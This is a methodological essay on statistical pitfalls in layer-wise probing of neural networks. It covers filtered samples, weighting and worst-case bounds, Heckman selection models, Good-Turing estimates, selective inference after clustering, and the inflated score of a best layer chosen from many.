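The group of tokens clustered at every layer can be very small. In the models that Specht and colleagues studied, 65% of tokens were clustered at an early layer and 40% at a late one, so the share clustered at both could be from 5% to 40%. Including more layers can only reduce this share. One layer where the algorithm works badly can therefore change the measured error at all the others.

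Even at the first layer, the error covers only items that the algorithm clusters at the last layer. These items become easy to cluster later, so the error at early layers may be lower than the error on all items at those layers.

Choosing a narrow group at the start avoids this dependence on later layers. Voita and colleagues used only the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces in one analysis, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. They found that models trained to predict the next word gradually lose information about the current one. They then repeated the analysis by another method, with 100 words drawn from the 5,000 most frequent, and got a very similar curve. This makes it less likely that the result holds only for the top 1,000, but neither analysis covers the roughly 27,000 rarer words and word pieces.

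### Rerunning the analysis without filters

When a study needs a filter, the researcher can measure the filter's effect by repeating the analysis without it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of this, although it is about explanations of language models' behaviour and does not compare layers.

Karvonen and colleagues used an AI agent to find unexpected behaviour in a model and test its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". For each behaviour, the researchers used the test results to write up to two true and up to two false claims that a particular edit would change it. Another AI model then had to predict whether each claim was true. The researchers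 tested three tools that read the first model's activations, and none improved these predictions.

That result came from a set of claims filtered to exclude those with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or effects that did not reproduce reliably. The researchers then reran the test without filters, which raised the number of claims for Gemma from 1,294 to 4,433. Performance was a few points lower because the added claims were harder to predict, but the tools still did not improve it.

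A secondary result did change. Karvonen and colleagues had also trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Neither differed clearly from Claude Opus, the comparison model, on the filtered claims, but both did slightly better than Opus on the full set, by 1.5 and 3.3 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The larger sample made small differences easier to detect, but the differences had also grown. The improvement was concentrated in the vaguer claims that the main filter had removed.

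A probing study could plot one curve across all layers with the filter, one without it, and one for only the items that the filter removes, and state how many items are behind each. If the first two curves have the same shape, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on the filter. If they differ, the third shows which layers account for the difference.

A rerun can restore only items with a measured result. Karvonen and colleagues called a claim true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They made no claims from edits with effects in between, so even the set of 4,433 excludes those edits.

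## Correcting an incomplete sample with weights and bounds

Sometimes a researcher can't score the missing items. She may be reanalysing a published dataset that contains only the retained items, or people may have to write the missing labels by hand. If she knows how many items of each kind are missing, she can often correct the error measured on the retained items, or at least work out how wrong it could be.

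Methods for correcting an incomplete sample with weights and bounds come mostly from survey statistics and economics. The tests described below used simulated data, surveys or tables of ordinary records, so how well these methods work on a neural network's representations is largely unknown.

### Counting the remaining items more than once

If a study keeps one rare word in ten, each rare word that remains can stand for ten, and the researcher can count its error ten times. This is inverse-probability weighting. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed it for surveys whose designers fix everyone's chance of selection in advance. If π_i is the chance that the study retains item i, Y_i is the probe's error on it and N is the size of the target population, then

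estimated error = (1/N) × Σ Y_i / π_i

where the sum covers only the retained items. An item enters the sum with probability π_i and adds Y_i / π_i when it does, so on average it adds exactly Y_i. The estimate is therefore unbiased.

Take 1,000 items in the proportions of the three-group example, with errors of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50. Suppose the study keeps all the common items, half the middling ones and a tenth of the rare ones:

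| Group | Items | Retained | Errors among retained | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 600 | 600 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Middling | 300 | 150 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Rare | 100 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 65 | | 140 |

Without weights, the error is 65/760 = 0.086. With them it is 140/1,000 = 0.14, which is correct.

In a probing study, nobody sets the chances of retention beforehand, so the researcher has to estimate them separately at each layer. The simplest estimate is the retention rate of each frequency band, which she can read from the retention table. If retention depends on several characteristics, such as frequency, word length and part of speech, she can follow *Causal Inference* (2017) and fit a model that uses them to predict whether an item is retained. She then weights each retained item by the inverse of its predicted probability of retention.

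Weighting can do harm when the model of the selection probabilities is wrong. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) tested weighting on 1,000 simulated samples at each of two sizes, 200 and 1,000 units. With a wrong model, the bias was worse in the larger samples.

Estimated weights usually don't add up to N, so many statisticians divide by the sum of the weights instead of N. This gives the Hájek estimator. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) finds that this estimator has advantages even when N is known. In the simulations of *Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (2026), probabilities that should have added up to 1 were off by as much as 0.055 without this adjustment, and confidence intervals were more reliable with it. When the weights come directly from the retention table, as in the example, they add up to N, so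 both methods give the same result.

Weighting the test items corrects only the mix of items, not the effect of training the probe on retained items.

### The cost in precision

A few heavily weighted items can dominate the result. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

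In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (600 × 1² + 150 × 2² + 10 × 10²) = 1,000,000 / 2,200, or about 455, so the study's 760 items give roughly the precision of 455. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) proves that the effective sample size can't exceed the number of units with an observed outcome, because weighting adds no information about units without one.

Even an effective sample size of 455 is optimistic, because the formula treats all items as equally variable. Results vary more among the rare items, where the probe is wrong half the time. If the 1,000 items are a sample from a larger body of text, an effective size of 455 implies a 95% margin of error of 3.2 points. Adding up the variance group by group gives 3.8 points, and two-thirds of that variance comes from the ten rare items. Another error among them would raise the estimate by one point.

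If only one rare item were left, its weight would be 100 and the effective sample size would fall to 89. The estimate would be 0.09 if the probe got that item right and 0.19 if not.

### When weighting fails

Weighting assumes that every kind of item has some chance of staying in the study, and that within each group, whether an item stays is unrelated to its error.

A filter on cluster size probably breaks the assumption about error. Suppose the ten rare words that pass the filter are the most typical ones, and the probe gets only two of them wrong instead of five. The weighted errors then add up to 30 + 60 + 20 = 110, so the estimate is 0.11 and weighting has removed only about half of the bias. Pan and Pan found this kind of selection within groups in their faithfulness tests.

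Researchers cannot test the assumption with the retained data alone, because it depends on the errors on the missing items. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of methods for incomplete data, calls the assumption "non-refutable" for this reason. Scoring even a small random sample of the missing items would test it, if researchers can get the labels for that sample.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is wholly absent from the sample. If only the 600 common items remain, every weight is 1, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives 0.05, the same as the uncorrected error. If only the rare items are absent, weighting restores the balance between common and middling items but gives 0.10 instead of 0.14. The software reports these figures without a warning.

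### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach that needs no assumption about the missing items. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains it with the law of total probability. The true error is the average of the error on retained items and the error on missing items, weighted by their shares. Nobody knows the error on the missing items, but it must be between 0 and 1. So if r is the retention rate and e is the error on retained items,

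r × e ≤ true error ≤ r × e + (1 − r)

If only the common 60% remain, with an error of 0.05, the lower limit is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the upper limit is 0.03 + 0.4 = 0.43. The width of the range always equals the missing share. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't narrow it, since the same share of the new data would be missing.

For the three layers in the earlier example, the bounds are:

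| Layer | Retention rate | Measured error | Possible true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| B | 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| C | 60% | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.43 |

The bounds are compatible with a true curve that falls, stays flat or triples.

Readers can also use the bounds to check published curves quickly. Suppose an early layer has all its items and an error of 0.14. Even if the probe made no mistakes on the items retained at a deep layer, the true error there could be as high as the share of items missing. So if the deep layer has lost 14% or more of its items, the retained items alone aren't enough to show that the error fell. In general, showing an improvement requires either a missing share smaller than the early layer's error or an assumption about the missing items.

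Bounds are too wide to be useful when little of the sample remains. Dalvi and colleagues kept about 4% of their tokens, so bounds on an error rate for all the tokens would be about 96 percentage points wide. Bounds on an average over classes can also be this wide. In the 100-class version of the example, if all but the ten common classes are lost, the average could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.905.

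Manski recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, and that Cochran later judged the results too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same complaint about worst-case bounds on treatment effects, which often include zero. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data can establish, and that anything narrower depends on assumptions. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. This seems right for error curves, because when the range is wide, any single figure depends almost entirely on a guess about the missing items.

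### Assumptions that narrow the range

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how far each narrows the bounds. For layer C, where 40% of the items are missing, this could look as follows:

| Assumption about the missing items | Their error | True error at layer C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.43 |
| They are at least as hard as the retained ones | 0.05 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.43 |
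| Their error is between half and double what it was at layer A | 0.1375 to 0.55 | 0.085 to 0.25 |
| Their error is the same as at layer A | 0.275 | 0.14 |
| They are exactly as hard as the retained ones | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A researcher who reports the measured error as if it applied to everything implicitly makes the assumption in the last row. Manski argues that such assumptions are rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

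The assumption that missing items are harder is reasonable for some tasks but not all. In the studies by Zhou and colleagues, probes identified rare words much more accurately than common ones. Comparing with layer A helps a lot, but it limits how much the network's processing of the missing items can change with depth, which is often what researchers want to measure.

A probe can do worse than random guessing on a rare class if it hardly ever predicts that class, as with the Russian superlatives in Li and Subramani's tests. With 12 classes, random guessing has an error rate of 0.917, so using that figure as the maximum error on the missing items may give a bound that is too low.

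Several samples can narrow the range further if they have the same true error but lose different items. Manski describes three doctors whose patients have survival rates somewhere in the ranges 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and both limits come from the two wider ranges. A probing study could do the same with random samples of one text collection if it used the same probe on all of them and a different filter on each.

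Researchers can also combine bounds with weights. Suppose the study keeps all the common items, half the mid-frequency ones and none of the rare ones, which make up 10% of the total. Bounds alone put the true error between 0.06 and 0.31. If retention among the mid-frequency items is unrelated to error, weighting can account for the missing ones. Only the error on the rare items is then unknown, and the range narrows to between 0.09 and 0.19.

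### Heckman's selection model

Weights can't remove the bias when retention depends on something unrecorded that also affects the error. Economists faced this problem when studying wages, because they can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and the reasons a person takes a job may also affect the wage. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, addressed it by modelling selection and outcome together. He pointed out that analysts' decisions, such as keeping only people with complete records, bias results in the same way as people's own choices.

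The model has two equations:

s = 1 if w·γ + u > 0, and s = 0 otherwise

y = f(x) + ε, observed only if s = 1

Here s shows whether the study retains the item, and y is the outcome. The recorded characteristics w and x affect retention and outcome respectively, and γ holds the coefficients of w. The terms u and ε stand for everything unrecorded. The model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The average outcome among retained items is then

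E[y | x, w, s = 1] = f(x) + ρσλ

where σ is the standard deviation of ε. The term λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is the standard normal density at w·γ divided by the probability of retention. It is about 0.20 for an item with a 90% chance of retention, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%, so the correction is largest for the kinds of items that the study usually loses.

To apply the model, the researcher first uses all the items to predict retention from w and calculates λ for each retained item. She then fits the outcome on the retained items, with λ as an extra variable. The f(x) from this fit describes the whole population.

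The Heckman selection model requires the recorded characteristics of the missing items, but not their outcomes. It works much better with an instrument, a variable that affects whether an item is retained but not its outcome. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) warns that an invalid instrument can make the results unreliable.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how much the instrument matters. He simulated 2,000 data points, dropped about half and trained neural networks to predict the outcome with a 90% interval. In the hardest setting, ρ was 0.9. The table shows results for the regions where most points were missing:

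| Method | Instrument available | Intervals containing the outcome (%) | Bias of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | yes | 64.4 | 0.441 |
| Weighting with the true probabilities | yes | 43.1 | 0.678 |
| Heckman, two steps | yes | 88.9 | 0.002 |
| Heckman, two steps | no | 40.3 | 0.778 |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | no | 84.7 | 0.582 |

(The standard deviation of the noise in the outcome was 0.5.)

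Weighting did worse than no correction, even though it used the exact selection probabilities. It gave the most weight to the points in the sample that had been least likely to be selected, and those points had the most unusual noise. The 84.7% in the last row is misleading. The predictions were badly biased, and the intervals contained the outcome only because they were so wide. When Howe fitted the model to published tables of benchmark results, without an instrument, 8 of 13 fits produced a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, a typical sign that the data can't determine the correlation.

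Howe suggests that the annotator or batch an item came from could serve as an instrument. This might work in a probing study with missing labels if the researcher assigned items to annotators at random and some annotators skipped more items than others. It would fail if the annotators who skipped more also labelled differently.

A probe's answer is also either right or wrong, which doesn't fit a model that assumes normally distributed errors. A researcher could instead use the probe's cross-entropy on each item as the outcome. *Domain Generalization via Heckman-type Selection Models* adapts Heckman's model to outcomes with two or more categories and tests it on benchmark datasets that combine data from several sources. Like Howe's work, it addresses bias in a model's training data, not the error of probes across layers.

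### Words that never appeared in the sample

If the target population is larger than the sample, for instance all English news text, some words won't be in the sample at all, and a retention table can't count them. The Good-Turing estimator, which *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, estimates how much of the text such words make up:

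unseen share ≈ number of words that occur exactly once / number of tokens in the sample

A word that occurs only once in a sample could easily have been missed, so a sample with many such words has probably missed many others that are about as rare. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how statisticians have used this idea to estimate how many species a survey missed and how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down.

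Suppose 600 words occur exactly once in a sample of 10,000 tokens. Then about 6% of the tokens in new text should be words that aren't in the sample. If the probe's error on the other 94% is 0.12, the worst-case bounds on its error on all text are 0.113 and 0.173.

The researcher must count the words before filtering them. Dalvi and colleagues discarded every word that occurred only once, so the estimate from their filtered data would be zero. The estimator also assumes independent draws, but rare words in real text tend to recur within the same passage.

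With independent draws, a sample of this size gives a fairly stable estimate of the unseen share. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the estimator in a theorem about false statements by language models, cites a result that the probability of the unseen share exceeding its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n), where n is the sample size. For 10,000 tokens and an excess of 3 percentage points, this limit is about 1 in 8,000. The number of unseen words is harder to estimate than their share, because the same 6% could consist of a few hundred words or many thousands. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) addresses this by moving its estimate of the number towards the middle of the possible range when the sample is fragile.

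*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) extends Good-Turing estimation to items that each have several features, as tokens do in a sparse autoencoder. The extended method could help estimate how often features that look dead in one sample would become active in more text, but it could not detect a concept for which the autoencoder never learned a feature. There appears to be no published application to sparse autoencoders.

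### Regression when the missing items leave no trace

Some datasets contain only the retained items, with no record of the rest. Heckman calls such a sample truncated. Without further information, the researcher can't estimate retention rates, so she can't use weights, bounds or Heckman's model.

In *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features*, Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) study a version of this problem in which they want to learn how a numerical outcome y depends on a vector x, but the dataset includes an item only if y falls in an unknown set of values. Star catalogues, for example, can miss several separate ranges of brightness. They assume that the set of included values consists of at most k intervals, where k is known, and that at least a known share of the items survives. They also assume that extreme values of x are rare and that the surviving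 vectors vary in every direction.

Their algorithm starts with an ordinary regression, which is biased but close enough to be useful, and uses it to simulate outcomes without truncation. It then sorts the real outcomes and counts how many simulated ones fall in each gap between neighbours. A gap with many simulated outcomes probably lies outside the unknown set, so the algorithm excludes the gaps with the most. Finally, it refits the regression, accounting for the estimated set.

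In simulations with 10-dimensional vectors and five intervals, the algorithm approached the true coefficients almost as fast as a method that was given the set in advance, while ordinary regression stayed biased. Unlike an earlier method in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024), the algorithm does not require x to follow a Gaussian distribution.

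Few probing studies fit this description. A probe that predicts a number, such as the distances in the tree diagrams of Dawes and colleagues, would fit if the dataset had lost items because of their true distance. Filters on frequency or cluster size depend instead on the word or its vector. Kouridakis and colleagues leave classification to future work, and they tested their algorithm only on synthetic data. The number of examples its guarantee requires grows steeply with the number of dimensions, which is 768 for BERT-Base, and more steeply still when few items survive. Even a perfect correction would only improve the probe. The researcher still could not measure its error on the missing items without their vectors.

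### Choosing a method

If the researcher has vectors and labels for the missing items, she should score them instead of correcting for their absence. Otherwise she should start with the worst-case bounds, which require only the retention rate and the measured error. If the target population extends beyond her sample, she should add the Good-Turing estimate to the missing share before computing the bounds.

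If the bounds are too wide to settle the question and the filter used a recorded property, such as word frequency, the researcher can weight each group with enough remaining items that one more error would not change the conclusion, and keep the bounds for the other groups. If the filter used cluster membership, or anything else related to how well the network represents an item, the weighted estimate may still be biased, so she should report it with the full bounds. Heckman's model is worth trying only with a convincing instrument, and truncated regression only for a numerical property whose missing items left no record.

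## Testing clusters and layers that were chosen from the same data

Weights and bounds deal with missing items, but they can't correct the result when a researcher chooses a cluster or layer and tests it on the same data. The chance variation that made the cluster or layer stand out is still in the data, so the test will tend to confirm her choice.

Neuroscientists call selecting and testing on the same data circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated it with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select the points in one brain region that responded differently to any two conditions. They then divided the scans, using half to train a classifier and half to test it. The classifier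 seemed to identify both the judgment task and the category of object more than 90% of the time, but the same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected the points without using the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the category, so the region showed evidence of information about the category but not the task.

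The classifier in this experiment was effectively a probe, and using separate test data did not prevent selection bias because the selection had already used those data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They could not tell how many of the papers' main conclusions depended on the circular analyses.

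Sorting items by their results has a similar effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in a group of neurons, split them by their initial activity, and then find that the initially less active ones became more active. In a probing study, suppose the probes at two layers each get 120 of the same 1,000 words wrong, with 80 words missed by both. If the researcher calls the first layer's 120 errors "hard words", the error rate on those words falls from 100% to 67% at the second layer, while the error rate on the other 880 rises from 0% to 4.5%. The two layers are equally accurate overall, but this split makes the second look better on hard words and worse on easy ones.

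### Two clusters from one cloud

Clustering can easily lead to double dipping, because algorithms such as k-means return as many clusters as the researcher requests, whether or not the data contain any. Suppose a researcher draws 100 numbers from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and asks k-means for two clusters. It will divide the numbers at a point near zero. The upper cluster will average about 0.8 and the lower one about −0.8, a difference of about 1.6.

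An ordinary test assumes she defined the clusters before seeing the numbers. Under that assumption, the standard error of the difference is 0.2, so 1.6 is eight standard errors from zero, which should happen by chance less than once in a trillion times. More data makes the mistake worse. With 1,000 numbers, the difference is still about 1.6, but that is 25 standard errors from zero.

In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 two-dimensional datasets of 100 points, each drawn from a single homogeneous cloud. They divided each dataset into three clusters and tested whether the means of a random pair differed. The ordinary test reported far too many significant differences. Chen and Witten (2022) got the same result with k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*.

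Shuffling the cluster memberships doesn't solve the problem, because random groups of 50 numbers would differ by about 0.2 and 1.6 would still look extraordinary. A fairer comparison is with other single clouds that k-means has split in two, where the two halves also differ by about 1.6. Abrahao's check with k-means on random points made this kind of comparison.

### Conditioning on the clusters that occurred

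Selective inference makes that comparison exact. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had suggested modelling the effect of selection on the results, but wrote that the methods did not yet exist. Gao and colleagues developed such a method for clusters. Their p-value is the probability that two clusters with the same true mean would have measured means at least as far apart as those observed, counting only datasets in which the algorithm finds these same clusters.

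To calculate it, they keep the rest of the data fixed, move the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres, and find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. In an example from Chen and Witten with 30 points in two dimensions, two of the three cluster centres are 4.37 apart, and k-means returns the same clusters at any distance above 3.59. Nobody would have tested this pair at a shorter distance, because k-means would have found different clusters, so the test compares 4.37 only with distances above 3.59.

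With ten points per cluster, a noise variance of 1 and no true difference, the probability of a distance greater than t is exp(−t²/0.4). The ordinary p-value is therefore exp(−47.7), or about 2 × 10⁻²¹. The selective p-value divides this by the probability of a distance above 3.59:

exp(−47.7) / exp(−32.2) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

Both p-values are tiny, as they should be, because Chen and Witten gave the groups different true means. If the distance had been 3.7, the ordinary p-value would still have been about 10⁻¹⁵, but the selective p-value would have been 0.13.

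If the method's assumptions hold, a selective test at the 5% level wrongly rejects at most 5% of the true null hypotheses that researchers end up testing. The test loses power because the calculation holds more of the data fixed than necessary. Chen and Witten, for instance, hold fixed each item's cluster assignment at every iteration of k-means, not just the last.

Both methods assume independent items and Gaussian noise with a known variance. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) points out that the researcher must also specify the whole clustering procedure in advance. If she tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the most attractive result, the p-value doesn't account for that choice.

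### Clusters in a network's latent space

*Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapted the approach to one feature at a time, and *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* extended it to clusters of latent representations. In the newer method, an already trained encoder converts each item into a vector, and k-means groups the vectors. The method then tests whether two clusters differ in the average of one input feature, such as the activity of one gene.

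Let z be that difference. Holding fixed everything in the data that is independent of z leaves a line of possible datasets,

X(z) = a + bz

where a and b come from the observed data and the noise covariance. The algorithm moves along this line and finds every z at which the encoder and k-means would produce the observed clusters. The encoder consists of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the latent vectors change linearly with z, and the squared distances that k-means compares are quadratic in z. The algorithm can therefore solve for the point where the next switch or change of cluster happens, step just past it, and run the encoder and k-means again. It collects all the intervals that give the observed clusters, and calculates the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to them.

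In simulations with no true clusters, the method's false positive rate stayed below the nominal 5% for datasets of 100 to 500 items and 250 to 1,000 features, with 10,000 trials per setting. When the clusters were real, it detected more differences than two other valid methods. One used only the interval around the observed z, and the other multiplied the ordinary p-value by the number of ways to assign the items to clusters, about 10⁹⁵ for 200 items and three clusters.

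The paper also applied the method to the activity of 1,000 genes in human immune cells, first with a single cell type and then with a mixture of three. The table shows how many genes each test found significant at the 5% level:

| Cells | Pair of clusters | Ordinary test | One interval | All intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 0 and 1 | 507 | 5 | 34 |
| One type | 0 and 2 | 426 | 26 | 99 |
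| One type | 1 and 2 | 717 | 6 | 78 |
| Three types | 0 and 1 | 668 | 436 | 639 |
| Three types | 0 and 2 | 452 | 208 | 279 |
| Three types | 1 and 2 | 732 | 656 | 699 |

If no gene truly differed between two clusters, a valid test would still flag about 50 of the 1,000. For the single cell type, the new method's counts are of that order, while the ordinary test flags hundreds. With three cell types, the new method still flags most of the genes that the ordinary test does. These counts can't confirm the error rate, because nobody knows which genes truly differ in these cells. They also aren't corrected for testing 1,000 genes at once.

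The guarantee holds only if the encoder is piecewise affine (made up of a finite number of linear pieces), its training data is independent of the data under test, and the noise in the inputs is Gaussian with a known covariance. In further simulations, the error rate stayed near 5% when the method estimated the variance from the data, but it sometimes exceeded 5% with non-Gaussian noise.

Language models don't meet these conditions, because attention is not piecewise affine and words are not numbers with Gaussian noise. The test also concerns the input features, so it can't show whether a probe makes more errors in one cluster than in another.

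### Splitting items and splitting values

A simpler idea is to find the clusters in one half of the items and test them on the other half. But the items in the second half don't have clusters yet, so the researcher has to assign them. In the single-cloud example, she would assign new numbers above zero to the upper cluster and those below zero to the lower one. The new clusters would again differ by 1.6, because she sorted the numbers by the quantity she is testing. Gao and colleagues found that the ordinary test still failed badly after this kind of split, as did Chen and Witten.

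Splitting the data does work if the outcome is something other than the position that determined the cluster. Suppose a researcher uses half of the items to train a probe and define the clusters. She then assigns the other half to clusters by their vectors and counts the probe's errors in each. If error is unrelated to cluster, the error rates will differ only by chance, so an ordinary test is valid. The test can show that the probe does better in one region of the latent space than in another, though not that the regions are separate groups. That is enough for many probing studies, and splitting works with any network and any clustering algorithm.

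The halves also have to be independent. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* notes that splitting does not achieve this when the observations depend on one another, as in a time series. Words from the same passage also depend on one another, so the researcher should keep each passage, or better, each document, entirely on one side of the split.

Data thinning avoids assigning new items by splitting each item's values instead. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, give a recipe for several distributions. For a value x from a normal distribution with mean μ and known variance σ², the researcher draws

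x₁ from N(εx, ε(1 − ε)σ²), and sets x₂ = x − x₁

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the information goes into each part. The parts have means εμ and (1 − ε)μ, and they are independent. She can cluster the items by x₁ and compare the same clusters on x₂. In the single cloud, x₂ would show no difference except by chance.

This depends on knowing the variance. If the researcher uses s² when the true variance is σ², the covariance between the two parts is ε(1 − ε)(σ² − s²) instead of zero. For example, if she splits the single cloud evenly and assumes a variance of 0.8 when it is 1, the correlation between the parts is 0.11, and some of the false difference carries over into the test. With 100 numbers, this is about 0.9 standard errors, but with 1,000 it is 2.8, enough to look significant.

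It's also unclear what the variance would mean for a probing study. A frozen network normally computes the same vector every time it receives the same input, so there is no measurement noise to estimate. The researcher would have to treat the natural variation among similar items as noise. She also can't thin a probe's right-or-wrong results, because Neufeld and colleagues show that their method doesn't work for outcomes with only two values. For error curves, splitting the items is usually better.

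### The best of 24 layers

Picking the best layer inflates its score even when every layer is equally good. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 0.80 at all 24 layers of a model, and the researcher tests each layer on 200 items, with independent errors. The standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028. On average, the highest of 24 independent normal values is 1.95 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer should show an accuracy of about

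0.80 + 1.95 × 0.028 = 0.855

The usual 95% interval around that figure runs from about 0.81 to 0.90 and excludes the true value. With 2,000 items per layer, the best layer would score about 0.817.

In practice, the errors are correlated, especially if the researcher scores the same words at every layer. A sample with unusually easy words raises all 24 scores together, which doesn't help any one layer stand out. If every pair of layers has correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks to

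1.95 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

| Correlation between layers | Expected score of the best layer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 |
| 0.5 | 0.839 |
| 0.7 | 0.830 |
| 0.9 | 0.817 |

The correlation was 0.70 in the earlier example, where two layers got 120 and 100 of 1,000 words wrong, including 80 that both got wrong. Real correlations are probably higher between neighbouring layers than between distant ones, so the table is only a rough guide. The excess is smaller if one layer is truly much better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on the choice.

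The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of items and report its accuracy on another. In the example, the reported score would then average 0.80. If there are too few items for two sets, the researcher can cross-validate by dividing the items into, say, five parts, choosing the layer using four, scoring it on the fifth, and repeating this for each part. She has to choose the layer again each time, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress for any kind of selection. Her choice may differ between rounds, so the average score describes the procedure of scanning and choosing rather than any particular layer. If she doesn't need a single best layer, she can report the accuracy of all 24 instead of choosing one.

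In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), Hai and Li trained probes to tell which of two demographic groups a sentence refers to. Their more realistic test used 300 sentences, of which only 30% mentioned a group and the rest had random labels. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random sentence from one group above a random sentence from the other. Most experiments used the middle layer, but they also scanned every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-Base for gender, race, religion and age. In all eight scans, the best layer was an earlier one that beat the last layer by 0.9 to 6.0 AUC points. Hai and Li advise practitioners to avoid the last layer and scan each model.

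Hai and Li scored each layer by cross-validation, keeping sentences built from the same template in the same fold. This protects the score of any one layer, but they describe no separate data for choosing among layers in the main text, so the best layer's advantage probably includes some luck. By their formula, the standard error of an AUC from 300 sentences is about 3.3 points when there is no signal. If all 12 layers of one of these models were equally good, the highest-scoring layer would beat the final layer by an average of 5.4 points with independent errors, 3.0 with a correlation of 0.7, and 1.7 with a correlation of 0.9. Selection alone could therefore explain the smallest gains, but a gain of 6.0 points is harder to explain that way.

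The last layer was not the best in any of the eight scans, but this is weak evidence too. If each of the 12 layers were equally likely to come out best, this would happen with probability (11/12)⁸, or about 50%. Layer 1 or 2 was best in five of the eight scans, which would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time if the scans were independent. But that pair was chosen after the results were known, and allowing for all 11 pairs of neighbouring layers raises the figure to as much as 5%. Hai and Li's explanation, that words such as "man" and "woman" are easiest to recognise near the input, is plausible and fits other probing results. Choosing the layers on some sentences and comparing them on others would test it better.

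### Shuffled labels

A permutation test shows how well an analysis scores when the labels are unrelated to the representations. The researcher shuffles the labels among the items, reruns the analysis, and repeats this many times. The p-value is (k + 1) / (m + 1), where m is the number of shuffles and k is the number that score at least as well as the real labels. Each shuffled run must repeat every step that used the labels, including any choice of layer.

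Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used such a test on the language model Llama-3.3-70B. The model received 100 slightly awkward requests, such as a request to write a message with an unkind premise. It answered 58 in some way and asked a clarifying question about the other 42. Jalal-Kamali trained probes at every fourth layer to predict the type of response from the model's vectors just before it began to respond. An inner round of cross-validation set the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights without using the test items. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two types of response, was 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 onward, with a peak of 0.866.

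For each layer, he reran the whole probing procedure on 200 shuffles of the labels. From layer 16 onward, the probe scored higher on the real labels than on any of the shuffles, giving p = 1/201, or about 0.005. These tests are valid for each layer, but not for the peak, which is the best of 20 layers. To test the peak, he could apply each shuffle to all the layers, record the highest score, and compare 0.866 with those 200 maxima. His result would almost certainly remain significant, because with 100 items the best of 20 layers would average only about 0.6 under shuffled labels, even if the layers' errors were independent.

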